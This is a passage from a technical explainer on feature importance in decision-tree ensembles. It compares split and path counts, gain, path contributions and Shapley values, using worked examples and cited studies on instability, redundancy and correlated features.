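|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Single-split trees | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula predicts about ten splits on A for each split on B, but the measured ratio never exceeded 2.62. In the deepest trees, most of the imbalance was already present at a correlation of 0.3, so correlation can't be the main cause there.

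A corrected formula, $1/(1 - \alpha\rho^2)$, allows for the fact that one split captures only part of a feature's signal. For a normally distributed feature, a split captures $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent. With $\alpha = 2/\pi$, the formula predicts a ratio of 2.35 at a correlation of 0.95, reasonably close to the 2.16 measured for single-split trees. The correction works less well for deeper trees. At depth 6, the best-fitting $\alpha$ is 0.60, which predicts a ratio of 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, but the measured ratio was 1.65. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions.

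Applying these ratios to SHAP importance also assumes that importance is proportional to split count. On the tumour data, the researchers divided each feature's SHAP importance by its number of splits. If the two were proportional, the result would be the same for every feature. The standard deviation of importance per split was 35 per cent of the average in single-split trees and 66 per cent in trees of depth 6. Split count is therefore only a rough guide to SHAP importance, especially in the deeper trees that people usually train.

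### Finding unstable pairs from split counts

Retraining a model many times is expensive, so Caraker and colleagues also propose a quick check on a single model. It compares the shares of trees, $U_j$ and $U_k$, that use two features:

$$Z = \frac{|U_j - U_k|}{\sqrt{\big(U_j(1-U_j) + U_k(1-U_k)\big)/T_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of trees adjusted for their dependence on each other, about 74 for 100 trees at a typical learning rate. The check flags a pair as possibly unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. It flags a pair with shares of 45 and 40 per cent, which give $Z = 0.6$, but not one with shares of 45 and 25 per cent, which give $Z = 2.6$.

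To evaluate the check, the researchers retrained the models and counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate was above 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were unstable:

| Data set | Features | Unstable pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 31% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 35% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 39% | 94% |
| German credit | 20 | 25% | 67% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 33% | 50% |
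| Digits (0 or 1) | 64 | 28% | 58% |
| Ames housing | 76 | 23% | 48% |
| Communities and crime | 126 | 38% | 67% |

Caraker and colleagues conclude that the check is precise on small, clean data sets and less precise on high-dimensional ones, where each feature has few splits. The diabetes data are an exception, with a precision of 50 per cent despite having only ten features. Even the low figures are better than flagging pairs at random, which would give a precision equal to the share of unstable pairs.

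The check also misses most unstable pairs, finding only 27 per cent of them on the breast cancer data. One likely reason is that it flags pairs with similar counts, whereas capture makes counts different. If one model uses A for most of the splits, $Z$ is large and the check doesn't flag the pair, even though a model trained with another seed might use B instead. Confirming that an unflagged pair's order is stable therefore still requires retraining the model.

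### Averaging over retrained models

The most direct remedy is to train several models with different seeds and average their scores. Caraker and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, DASH, which also varies the settings and selects models that use different features. In their simulations, DASH scores were no more stable than scores averaged over models that differed only in seed. One could average split counts or path frequencies in the same way.

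In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging SHAP importance over 25 models cut the flip rate within groups from 19 to 4 per cent. Real data can require many more models. For the perimeter and area of breast tumours, the flip rate was 45 per cent with one model and still 30 per cent with averages of 25. It was 0 with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models for this test, so every such average would have been the same. To get the flip rate down to 5 per cent, they estimate the number of models as

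$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two features' scores and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. For this pair, $M$ is about 120.

Comparing a single tree with other good trees can also help. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the importance ranking from the best small tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal ones. On a banking data set, the two rankings mostly disagreed, with a rank correlation of −0.22. The ranking from the best 100 trees was much closer to the ranking from all 10,000, with a correlation of 0.64.

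Another option is to count how many good models use a feature at all. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for linear models limited to a few features. A feature that appears in nearly all of the models is hard to replace, while an intermediate share may mean that a correlated feature can take its place. A correlated feature can still displace the real signal in these counts. In one simulation, feature 599 was among the most frequent features instead of feature 600, the real signal.

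Averaged counts no longer describe the model in use. Suppose a bank's model tests income in 80 trees and debt ratio in 10, and a retrained model does the reverse. Each feature then averages 45. A customer refused by the first model would learn that the two features are equally frequent, although that model relied mostly on tests of income. The bank could avoid this mismatch by also averaging the models' predictions, but it would then be using a different classifier.

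When the aim is to debug a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores alongside the average. They report that averaging is more accurate, but they count equal importance for every feature in a group as the correct answer. They acknowledge that if a model uses A and not B, an explanation in which only A matters is also legitimate.

### Reporting ties

An analyst can keep the scores but leave features unranked when their order is unstable. In the lending example, the analyst would name income and debt ratio as joint main factors. The explanation is then incomplete and could leave out a lot of detail, since five tied features can have 120 possible orders.

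One cautious method ranks two features only if the confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap. In Caraker and colleagues' simulations, it ranked about 22 of 40 correlated pairs, with flip rates of 0.2 to 3.1 per cent among those. Features left tied may still differ, since an analyst with only five models may have too little data to see which one usually comes first.

### Counting groups together

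A group count asks whether any member of a group $G$ is on the path:

$$P_G(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}[\,\text{some feature in } G \text{ is on the path of } x \text{ in tree } b\,].$$

In the spam example, 90 paths test either the link column or the "http" column, so the link signal returns to first place, ahead of "free". Adding the two columns' separate counts gives the same result here, but in other cases it would double-count any path that tests both. With signed features, the analyst also has to match the signs, grouping a plus on "contains a link" with a minus on "contains no link".

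Group counts are biased towards large groups. If ten noise features each appear independently on 10 per cent of paths, at least one of them appears on 65 per cent, so the group would rank above "free". *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014), which studies a different importance score, suggests rescaling that score when the aim is to give priority to small groups. A user of path counts could instead compare each group's count with the count expected by chance for a group of the same size.

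The analyst also has to choose the groups. Caraker and colleagues suggest a correlation above 0.5 as a starting point, while Zhou and colleagues use correlations between features after taking the outcome into account. Neither rule guarantees that the features in a group are interchangeable. In the Lending Club data, age and credit history would form a group, and the group count would hide that age contributed three times as much as credit history. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) urges caution when some groups are much more strongly correlated than others, because ordinary training still treats every feature separately.

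### Removing the correlation during training

Fröhlich and colleagues change how the forest chooses its splits. At each node, they give the training examples different weights for each candidate feature, so that the candidate is roughly independent of the other features in the weighted data. The weight of an example with value $x_j$ for the candidate and values $x_{-j}$ for the other features is

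$$w_j = \frac{\Pr(X_j = x_j)}{\Pr(X_j = x_j \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j})}.$$

In one example, two yes/no features, X₁ and X₂, are each "yes" half of the time and agree in 80 per cent of examples. The outcome equals X₁, and X₂ has no effect. Without weights, the outcome is "yes" for 80 per cent of the examples with X₂ = yes and 20 per cent of those with X₂ = no, so X₂ looks useful. The weighting formula gives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to examples where the features agree and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to those where they disagree. All four combinations then have equal total weight, and the outcome is "yes" half of the time whichever value X₂ takes, so a split on X₂ no longer reduces impurity.

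In their simulations, the hardest case had two real features, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the same noise feature, among 100 features in total. They measured how well impurity-based importance separated real features from noise, where 1 is perfect:

| Features | Examples | Standard forest | Weighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |
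| Three values | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Three values | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |

A score of 0.417 results when the noise feature ranks first and the two real ones rank second and third. The weights almost completely corrected this ranking for three-valued features with 5,000 examples, but made no difference with 500.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples, because a few rare ones can carry most of the weight. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore set a minimum for this number. Raising the minimum protects predictive accuracy but removes less of the correlation. With the minimum at 25 per cent of the examples at a node, accuracy on ordinary test data stayed close to that of a standard forest.

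As with Nembrini and colleagues' shuffled copies, the corrected counts come from a new forest, so they can't explain a standard forest's prediction.

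## Why a feature on the path may not have affected the prediction

Chance selection and correlation are not the only reasons a count can mislead. Even if every split in a model uses an informative feature, it is a mistake to argue from the decision path like this:

1. The tree contains a split on feature A.
2. This input passed through that split.
3. So the prediction depended on A.

Confirming that an input passed through a split on a feature doesn't establish that the feature affected the prediction. Take a tree that outputs 1 if A or B is "yes" and 0 otherwise. It tests A first and outputs 1 if A is yes. If A is no, it tests B. An input with A = no and B = yes follows the path A− B+, so each feature gets a path count of 1. But when B is yes, the output is 1 whatever A is. The test on A only affected which leaf the input reached, and both of the leaves it could have reached output 1.

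### Sufficient sets

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, ask which feature values fix the class by themselves. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the class that the model gives to an input $x$. For a particular input $v$, a set of features $X$ is sufficient if every possible input that agrees with $v$ on those features gets the same class:

$$x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

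A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. In the "A or B" example, {A, B} is sufficient, but the only minimal sufficient set is {B}.

In a single tree, the features on an input's path always form a sufficient set, because any input with the same values for them reaches the same leaf. The path is redundant if at least one of its features can be removed and the remaining tests still determine the class.

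Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone reads or skips a post. The tree predicts "skips" for long posts and "reads" for short posts that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "reads" if the author is known and "skips" if not. The path for a short follow-up by a known author tests length, thread and author, but the thread test is redundant because the tree predicts "reads" for any short post by a known author.

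A path can also leave out features that are enough to determine the class. For a long follow-up by an unknown author, the tree tests only the length and predicts "skips". But the thread and the author also form a minimal sufficient set, because the person skips follow-ups by unknown authors whatever their length. Shortening this post would therefore not change the prediction, even though length is the only feature on its path.

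So a feature can help fix the class even if changing that feature alone would not change the class. If some sufficient set leaves the feature out, the features in that set keep the class the same. Changing a single feature can therefore change the class only if that feature is in every minimal sufficient set.

### How much of a path can be redundant

Izza and colleagues prove that the redundant part of a path can be arbitrarily large. They group yes/no features into pairs and define the output as 1 when both features of at least one pair are "yes". With four features and the input yes, no, yes, yes, a tree from a standard learning program tests all four, although the last two are enough to determine the output. With $n$ features, a path can test all $n$ when two are enough. Pruning wouldn't help, because removing any node from the four-feature tree would change some of its predictions.

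A different tree might still avoid the problem. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* rules this out for an even simpler function, which is 1 if at least one of $m$ features is "yes". Every tree that computes this function, and never tests a feature whose value it already knows, has a path with $m$ tests where one suffices:

1. Whichever feature the root tests, a "yes" settles the output, so that branch ends in a leaf.
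2. After a "no", the tree still has to find out whether any of the other $m-1$ features is "yes". This is the same problem with one feature fewer.
3. The argument repeats until one feature is left. An input for which only this feature is "yes" collects $m-1$ "no" answers before the "yes" that would have been enough by itself.

The theorem guarantees one such path, but how many inputs take a long path depends on the data. Suppose an alarm goes off if any of 20 sensors trips. If each sensor tripped half the time, independently of the others, the average path would have about two tests. But if sensors trip rarely and one at a time, and all are equally likely to trip, the average path to an alarm has 10.5 tests, of which 9.5 are redundant.

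Averaging over a forest helps somewhat. If the trees test the sensors in random order, the tripped sensor is on every path, and each of the other 19 is on the 50 per cent of paths that test it before the tripped one. The ranking is therefore right, but growing more trees won't lower the other sensors' 50 per cent. A sensor on 50 per cent of paths may also have been relevant. When two sensors trip, each is on half of the paths, because a tree stops at whichever it tests first, though either alone would have set off the alarm.

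Counting only positive splits works perfectly for the alarm, since the only "yes" on a path is the tripped sensor. But it can count the wrong feature in a tree that outputs 1 only if A *and* B are "yes". If the tree tests A first, an input with A = yes and B = no follows the path A+ B− to output 0. The "no" for B is enough to fix that output, so A is redundant, but the positive count includes only A.

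### How to find redundant tests

To find out whether a feature is redundant, one lets it take any value, keeps the other tests on the path fixed, and checks whether a leaf with a different class becomes reachable. The four-feature tree has four leaves with output 0. The input yes, no, yes, yes can't reach any of them, for these reasons:

| Tests on the way to the leaf | Features that block this input |
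|---|---|
| x₁ no, x₃ no | x₁, x₃ |
| x₁ no, x₃ yes, x₄ no | x₁, x₄ |
| x₁ yes, x₂ no, x₃ no | x₃ |
| x₁ yes, x₂ no, x₃ yes, x₄ no | x₄ |

A sufficient set needs at least one blocking feature from every row. One row has only x₃ and another has only x₄, so every sufficient set must contain both. These two features also block the other two leaves, so {x₃, x₄} is the only minimal sufficient set.

Izza and colleagues give an algorithm that checks a path for redundancy in time proportional to the size of the tree. To get a minimal set, they remove redundant features one at a time, repeating the check after each removal. If there are several minimal sets, the order of removal determines which one they find. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but any minimal set can be found quickly, and in their experiments removing the redundancy took at most 5.4 seconds per tree.

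### Redundancy in trees trained on real data

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public data sets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI), which aims to produce readable trees, had a limit of six levels. ITI, an older program, had no such limit and usually grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9 per cent of those in the ITI trees were redundant. The table also gives the share of all possible inputs that follow a redundant path:

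| Data set | IAI: redundant paths | IAI: inputs affected | ITI: redundant paths | ITI: inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% |
| Adult | 33% | 25% | 75% | 91% |
| Spambase | 37% | 12% | 76% | 98% |
| Mushroom | 80% | 44% | 50% | 31% |
| Car | 86% | 89% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 32.1% | 20.1% | 46.9% | 37.7% |

The figures for inputs give every combination of feature values equal weight. The share of real emails with redundant paths could therefore be much lower than the 98 per cent given for Spambase, a collection of emails, or slightly higher. The figures for paths are more likely to be too low, because a sufficient set has to determine the class even for combinations that never occur, such as a message that contains "http" but no link. Excluding these combinations would leave every redundant path redundant and might make others redundant too.

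A path in a deep tree can test many more features than the prediction needs. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* reports a path of 16 tests in the ITI tree for the Adult data where five features suffice. But that data set has only 12 features, so some of the 16 tests must repeat a feature, and counting only first appearances already excludes those repeats.

Redundancy is also common in very small trees. All 24 trees that the paper lists from textbooks and surveys have at least one redundant path. An algorithm designed to find the best small tree produced a tree with eight paths for classifying tic-tac-toe positions, and six of those paths are redundant. One path checks five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

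### Why forests are harder

In a single tree, every leaf has a class, so the check can go through the leaves of the other classes one by one. In a forest, the prediction changes only if an input reaches a combination of leaves, one in each tree, that gives another class the majority. A forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations, many of which no input can reach because the tests leading to their leaves contradict each other.

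A fast method for checking whether a set of features is sufficient in any forest would also solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C" can all hold at once. We can turn each of the $m$ conditions into a small tree that votes "yes" if the condition holds, then add $m-1$ trees that always vote "no". The forest then outputs "yes" only if all $m$ conditions hold. If some input gives "no", the empty set of features is sufficient for that output exactly when the forest outputs "no" for every input, which means the conditions can't all hold. Satisfiability is NP-complete, like the problem of finding the smallest tree.

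This is a worst case, and for a forest as small as the spam filter one can simply try all eight messages. The example message contains a link and the word "free" and comes from an unknown sender. It has two minimal sufficient sets:

- {L yes, F yes}, which guarantees the votes of trees 1 and 3;
- {L yes, K no}, which guarantees the votes of trees 2 and 3.

All three features are on the message's paths, but the link and either one of the other two are enough for the "spam" prediction. Removing the link would change the prediction to "not spam". Removing the word "free" (F) or making the sender known (K) would not change it, but doing both would. F and K therefore play equivalent roles in this prediction, yet F has a path frequency of 67 per cent and K has one of 33 per cent.

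None of the three paths is redundant on its own. The redundancy arises only when the forest combines the votes, so checking the trees one at a time can't find it. That check is still worth making before counting, because it takes little computation and improves other explanations. For example, if the message lacks the word "free", tree 3 follows the path L+ F− K−, where F− is redundant. Dropping it reduces F's path count from 2 to 1, while L and K, which form the only minimal sufficient set for that message, keep their counts of 2.

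### Same predictions, different counts

Tree 3 could test K before F. If a message has a link, the tree would then output "spam" if the sender is unknown, and otherwise test for the word "free". Its output would stay the same for every message, so the forest's votes wouldn't change. But the example message would follow the path L+ K− through tree 3, so F's path count would fall from 2 to 1 and K's would rise from 1 to 2.

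The order of features in a tree can be a matter of luck. If all eight messages are equally common in the training data, then among the messages that contain a link, splitting on F or on K reduces Gini impurity by the same amount, 0.125. A few extra messages of one kind could determine which of the two the algorithm splits on first.

Larger changes are possible because the whole forest classifies every message exactly as tree 3 does by itself. Three copies of tree 3 would therefore make the same predictions as the original forest, though not always by the same number of votes. For the example message, the path counts would be:

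| Forest | L | F | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree 3 tests K before F | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Three copies of tree 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three copies of the reordered tree 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The counts for F and K can each take any value from 0 to 3 without changing any predicted class. A count therefore depends on both the function and how the trees express it.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) discusses implementation invariance, the requirement that models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation. Path counts do not meet this requirement, and neither do some popular measures of a feature's effect.

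The paper also describes oblivious trees, in which all splits at the same level use the same feature and threshold. The boosting library CatBoost builds such trees. An oblivious tree tests every input on every feature it uses, so path counts without signs give every prediction the same explanation. Any ordinary tree can be rewritten in this form without changing its predictions. An oblivious version of tree 3 would test all three features for every message, even though a message without a link is never spam.

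### The Fever and Cough trees

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, constructed a pair of trees to show that a feature's count can fall when the model relies on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, present a version with these scores:

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
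| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Model B adds 10 points for a cough. Averaged over patients with and without a fever, a cough raises the score by 40 points in model A and 50 in model B. The average effect of a fever is 40 points in both models. Model A tests Fever first and then Cough in both branches, and model B reverses the order. The split count of Cough therefore falls from 2 in model A to 1 in model B, even though its effect is larger, while that of Fever rises from 1 to 2.

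Path counts are the same in both models because every patient passes one test on each feature, so Fever and Cough are always tied. This avoids the wrong ranking in model B but misses the larger effect of Cough.

The split count falls because of splits that barely change the prediction. Each tree has one split between two leaves with scores of about 0. Lundberg and colleagues explain that these splits were not pruned because of tiny differences, which they rounded away in the figure. Without these splits, both features would have a split count of 1 in both models. If the four combinations of symptoms were equally common, the average path frequency of Cough would then rise from 50 to 100 per cent, which is the right direction.

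But path counts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives 80 points for both symptoms together and 0 otherwise, and tests Cough first. After retraining, it gives 90 points for both symptoms and tests Fever first. The average effect of Cough rises from 40 to 45 points, but its average path frequency falls from 100 to 50 per cent, because patients without a fever no longer reach the test for a cough.

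### When a record of the tests is enough

A defender of path counts can reply that the path records what the tree computed. The tree tested A before B, but it never computed a minimal sufficient set. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* takes this view and treats every feature with a limit on the path as contributing to the explanation.

For some questions, it matters which features the tree tested, even if they didn't affect the prediction. If a lender has promised not to use postcodes, a test on the postcode breaks the promise even if the applicant would have got the same answer without it. If a clinic follows a tree and orders medical tests one at a time, the path shows which tests the patient needs to have, including those that turn out to be redundant.

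The record also matters to people who use the tree's written rules and want to know how retraining changed them. One measure in *Backward Compatibility* counts the features that appear on only one of the old and new paths, then divides by the total number of features. If retraining makes the "A or B" tree test B first, the path for A = no and B = yes shrinks from two features to one, and the measure is 0.5. Staff who apply the rule by hand would notice the difference. But every prediction is the same, so someone using the measure to check whether the model now behaves differently would get the wrong impression.

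A test that is redundant for predicting the class can still affect a score. In the "A or B" tree, 60 per cent of the training examples in the leaf for A = yes might belong to class 1, compared with 95 per cent in the leaf for A = no and B = yes. Both leaves predict class 1, but in a forest that averages these percentages, the test on A could change the overall prediction. The same can happen in boosted trees, which add up scores.

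If a feature is on none of an input's decision paths, changing it can't change the prediction, because the input still reaches the same leaf in every tree. This is also true if several such features change together. A path frequency of zero therefore rules out this kind of effect, although a high frequency doesn't establish one. A positive-split count of zero doesn't rule it out, because these counts leave out the splits where the answer was "no".

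## How counts compare with measures of a feature's effect

A feature on the decision path may have changed the prediction a lot, a little or not at all, and path frequency treats all three cases alike. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) makes the same objection to split counts, which ignore how large an effect each split has. Other measures add the size of each test's effect instead of adding 1 per test. Some use the change in how mixed the classes are, and others use the change in the model's output.

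### Impurity decrease

Total impurity decrease, which many libraries call gain, adds up what a feature's splits achieve on the training data:

$$\text{Gain}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ \sum_{t \text{ on } j} r_t\,\Delta i(t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the share of training examples that reach split $t$, and $\Delta i(t)$ is the impurity decrease there. If every product $r_t\,\Delta i(t)$ were 1, the double sum would be the split count.

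For the spam filter, suppose each feature is true of a message with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Let $p$ be a node's spam score, the share of messages reaching it that the tree goes on to label as spam. The node's Gini impurity is then $2p(1-p)$. At the root of tree 1, $p$ is 25 per cent and the impurity is 0.375. The split on F sends half of the messages to a pure leaf and half to a node with an impurity of 0.5, so the decrease is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. The split on L removes the remaining 0.25. Averaged over the three trees, the total decrease is 0.260 for L, 0.083 for K and 0.063 for F. K scores higher than F, although each has two splits, because tree 3 tests F first and the later split on K removes more impurity than the split on F.

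Gain describes the whole model. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, define a version for a single input $x$. It adds up the changes in impurity along the path:

$$\text{Local gain}_j(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ \sum_{\substack{t \text{ on } j \\ t \text{ on the path of } x}} \big(i(t) - i(t_x)\big),$$

where $t_x$ is the node that $x$ goes to after $t$. Averaging this over the training examples gives back the ordinary gain.

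For the example message (with "free", a link and an unknown sender), local gain is 0.365 for L, 0.083 for F and −0.042 for K. K's score is negative because the "unknown sender" branch raises tree 2's spam score from 25 to 50 per cent, where the classes are evenly mixed. An unknown sender makes spam more likely but the class less certain. Local gain therefore adds a size to the path count but doesn't show which class the feature favours, since a positive score can mean greater certainty about either class.

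### Contributions along the path

To get a direction, one can follow the output instead of the impurity. Let $m(t)$ be the average output among the training examples at node $t$, such as the share that belong to the class in question. The path contribution of a feature is

$$c_j(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ \sum_{\substack{t \text{ on } j \\ t \text{ on the path of } x}} \big(m(t_x) - m(t)\big).$$

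For boosted trees, the formula omits the $1/B$. Many papers credit this method to Ando Saabas, who described it in a 2014 blog post. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) had already adapted an earlier method for numerical outcomes for use with classifiers.

For the filter, the output is the share of trees that vote for spam. It averages 7/24 over all messages and is 1 for the example message. The contributions have to account for the difference, 17/24:

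| Tree | Spam score along the path | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | F 1/4, L 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | K 1/4, L 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/8 → 3/4 → 1 | L 3/8, F 1/4 |

Adding up each feature's changes and dividing by three gives 11/24 for L, 1/6 for F and 1/12 for K, which sum to 17/24.

Path contributions handle minor features better than counts do. In the earlier example of a score equal to $x + 2b$, the two features tie on first appearances. The contribution of $b$ is always 1 or −1, while the contribution of $x$, cut into eight steps, averages 0.25 in size.

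But the result depends on the order of the tests. Tree 1 labels a message as spam only if it has both the word "free" and a link, so both features are equally necessary. Yet F contributes 1/4 and L contributes 1/2, because the tree tests L last. Lundberg and colleagues show that this bias affects every function that requires several conditions at once. Suppose there are three independent conditions that are each met half the time. If all three are met, the output goes from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the last test gets four times as much credit as the first. Path frequency gives all three equal weight here, which is the better answer.

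Gain and path contributions are also closely related. In a single tree with variance as the impurity measure, a feature's gain is the average over the training examples of its path contribution multiplied by the outcome. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) discusses this identity. In tree 1, F contributes 1/4 to every message with "free", and two of the eight possible messages are spam, both with "free". The average is 2/8 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is half of the Gini decrease of 1/8 because Gini impurity is twice the variance. A split that looks good only by chance on the training data can therefore inflate both measures. When Loecher included passenger numbers in a forest that predicted who survived the *Titanic*, the meaningless number had sizable importance by both measures.

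### Shapley values

A tree reveals the features of an input in one fixed order. Shapley values average over every possible order. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ have the input's values and the others vary. With $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The example message needs eight values of $v$. If we know only that there is a link, trees 1 and 2 each vote for spam half of the time and tree 3 does so three quarters of the time, so $v(\{L\}) = (1/2 + 1/2 + 3/4)/3 = 14/24$. In units of 1/24, the eight values are:

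| Known features | none | L | F | K | L, F | L, K | F, K | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output × 24 | 7 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 24 |

The increases in each of the six orders, again in units of 1/24, are:

| Order | L | F | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, F, K | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| L, K, F | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| F, L, K | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| F, K, L | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| K, L, F | 10 | 4 | 3 |
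| K, F, L | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 58 | 22 | 22 |

Dividing the totals by 6 × 24 gives 29/72 for L and 11/72 each for F and K. These also sum to 17/24.

The tie between F and K is correct. Tree 1 requires L and F, tree 2 requires L and an unknown sender, and tree 3 requires L and at least one of the other two. Exchanging "contains 'free'" for "unknown sender" therefore leaves the vote share unchanged for every message, so the two conditions play identical roles in the function. Only the Shapley values in this comparison reflect that:

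| Measure | L | F | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path frequency | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Gain, whole filter | 0.260 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Local gain | 0.365 | 0.083 | −0.042 |
| Path contribution | 0.458 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Shapley value | 0.403 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

Testing K before F in tree 3 would swap their path contributions as well as their path counts, but the Shapley values would stay the same.

Shapley values are the only scores that add up to the total, treat interchangeable features alike, and never fall when the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every context as before. Lundberg and colleagues found that split count, gain and path contributions all lack the last property, and the Fever and Cough trees are an example of this failure. The Banzhaf value, a related measure that weights all sets $S$ equally, has that property but does not always add up to the total. It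 gives L 0.406 and the other two features 0.156 each, which is slightly more in total than the 17/24 to be explained.

Like a count, a Shapley value can be nonzero for a feature that made no difference to the prediction. Take the earlier tree that outputs 1 if A or B is "yes", and an input with A = no and B = yes. B = yes makes the output 1 whatever A is. B gets a Shapley value of 3/8, but A still gets −1/8, because A = no lowers the expected output when B is unknown.

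Sutera and colleagues prove that gain can be a Shapley value. If a forest picks the feature for each split completely at random, all orders of the features occur equally often, so averaging over the trees also averages over the orders. A feature's gain is then its Shapley share of the information that all the features carry about the outcome, provided that data and trees are unlimited, features are categorical, each split has one branch per category, and entropy is the impurity measure. In ordinary forests, which choose the best of several candidate features for each split, an informative feature can have zero gain because stronger ones mask it.

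### One function, two rankings

With $M$ features, the formula needs $2^M$ values of $v$. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm makes Shapley values practical for large forests by using the structure of the trees. Its path-dependent version follows the input at splits on known features. At a split on an unknown feature, it goes down both branches and weights each by its share of the training examples. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from a set of background examples. In the spam filter, where the features are independent, both versions give the values above.

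When features are correlated, the path-dependent version can give different attributions for two trees that compute the same function. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two such trees with features X₁ and X₂ between −1 and 1. Both output 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, they output 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. The first tree tests X₂ and then, only if X₂ is positive, X₁. The second tests X₁ first and then X₂ in both branches. In the data, X₂ is negative for 34 per cent of inputs and positive for 66 per cent. Both features are negative for 33 per cent of inputs, and X₁ is negative while X₂ is positive for 27 per cent.

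For an input with negative X₁ and positive X₂, the output is 1, which is 0.740 below the average. The path-dependent version divides this shortfall differently in the two trees:

| Version | Tree | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | Tests X₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent | Tests X₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional | Either | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The ranking flips for every input in this region, which contains 27 per cent of inputs. A training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree, since the weighted Gini impurity after the first split is 0.319 for one and 0.317 for the other. More data would not remove the difference. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of trees with equal predictions, where a feature's path-dependent value is positive for one tree and negative for the other.

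Path frequencies happen to be the same in Filom's two trees for inputs whose TreeSHAP ranking flips from one tree to the other, because both trees test both features on those inputs. They differ for inputs with negative X₂, where the first tree stops after one test.

### Choosing the background data

The interventional version depends only on the function and the chosen background. Suppose we explain the example message against an inbox in which every sender is unknown, while "free" and links still each appear independently with probability 1/2. The average vote share is now 10/24, and the Shapley values are 11/24 for L, 1/8 for F and 0 for K. The message and the filter haven't changed, but K gets 0 because an unknown sender no longer distinguishes this message from the others. These values are appropriate for explaining why the message stood out in that inbox, but the zero would mislead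 someone who wants to know whether a known sender would have mattered.

The size of the background also affects the accuracy of the estimate. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* notes that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 examples, and that the mean squared error of the estimate is typically inversely proportional to their number. Going from 100 to 1,000 therefore reduces the typical error by a factor of about three but takes ten times as much computation.

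Filling in features independently also creates inputs that could never occur, such as a message that contains "http" but no link. The conditional version avoids this by averaging only over inputs that share the known values, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If the "http" column always matches the link column and a forest tests only the link column, the conditional version gives both columns equal values. The interventional version and path frequency both give "http" zero. The paper describes the conditional values as true to the data and the interventional values as true to the model.

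### Local MDI+

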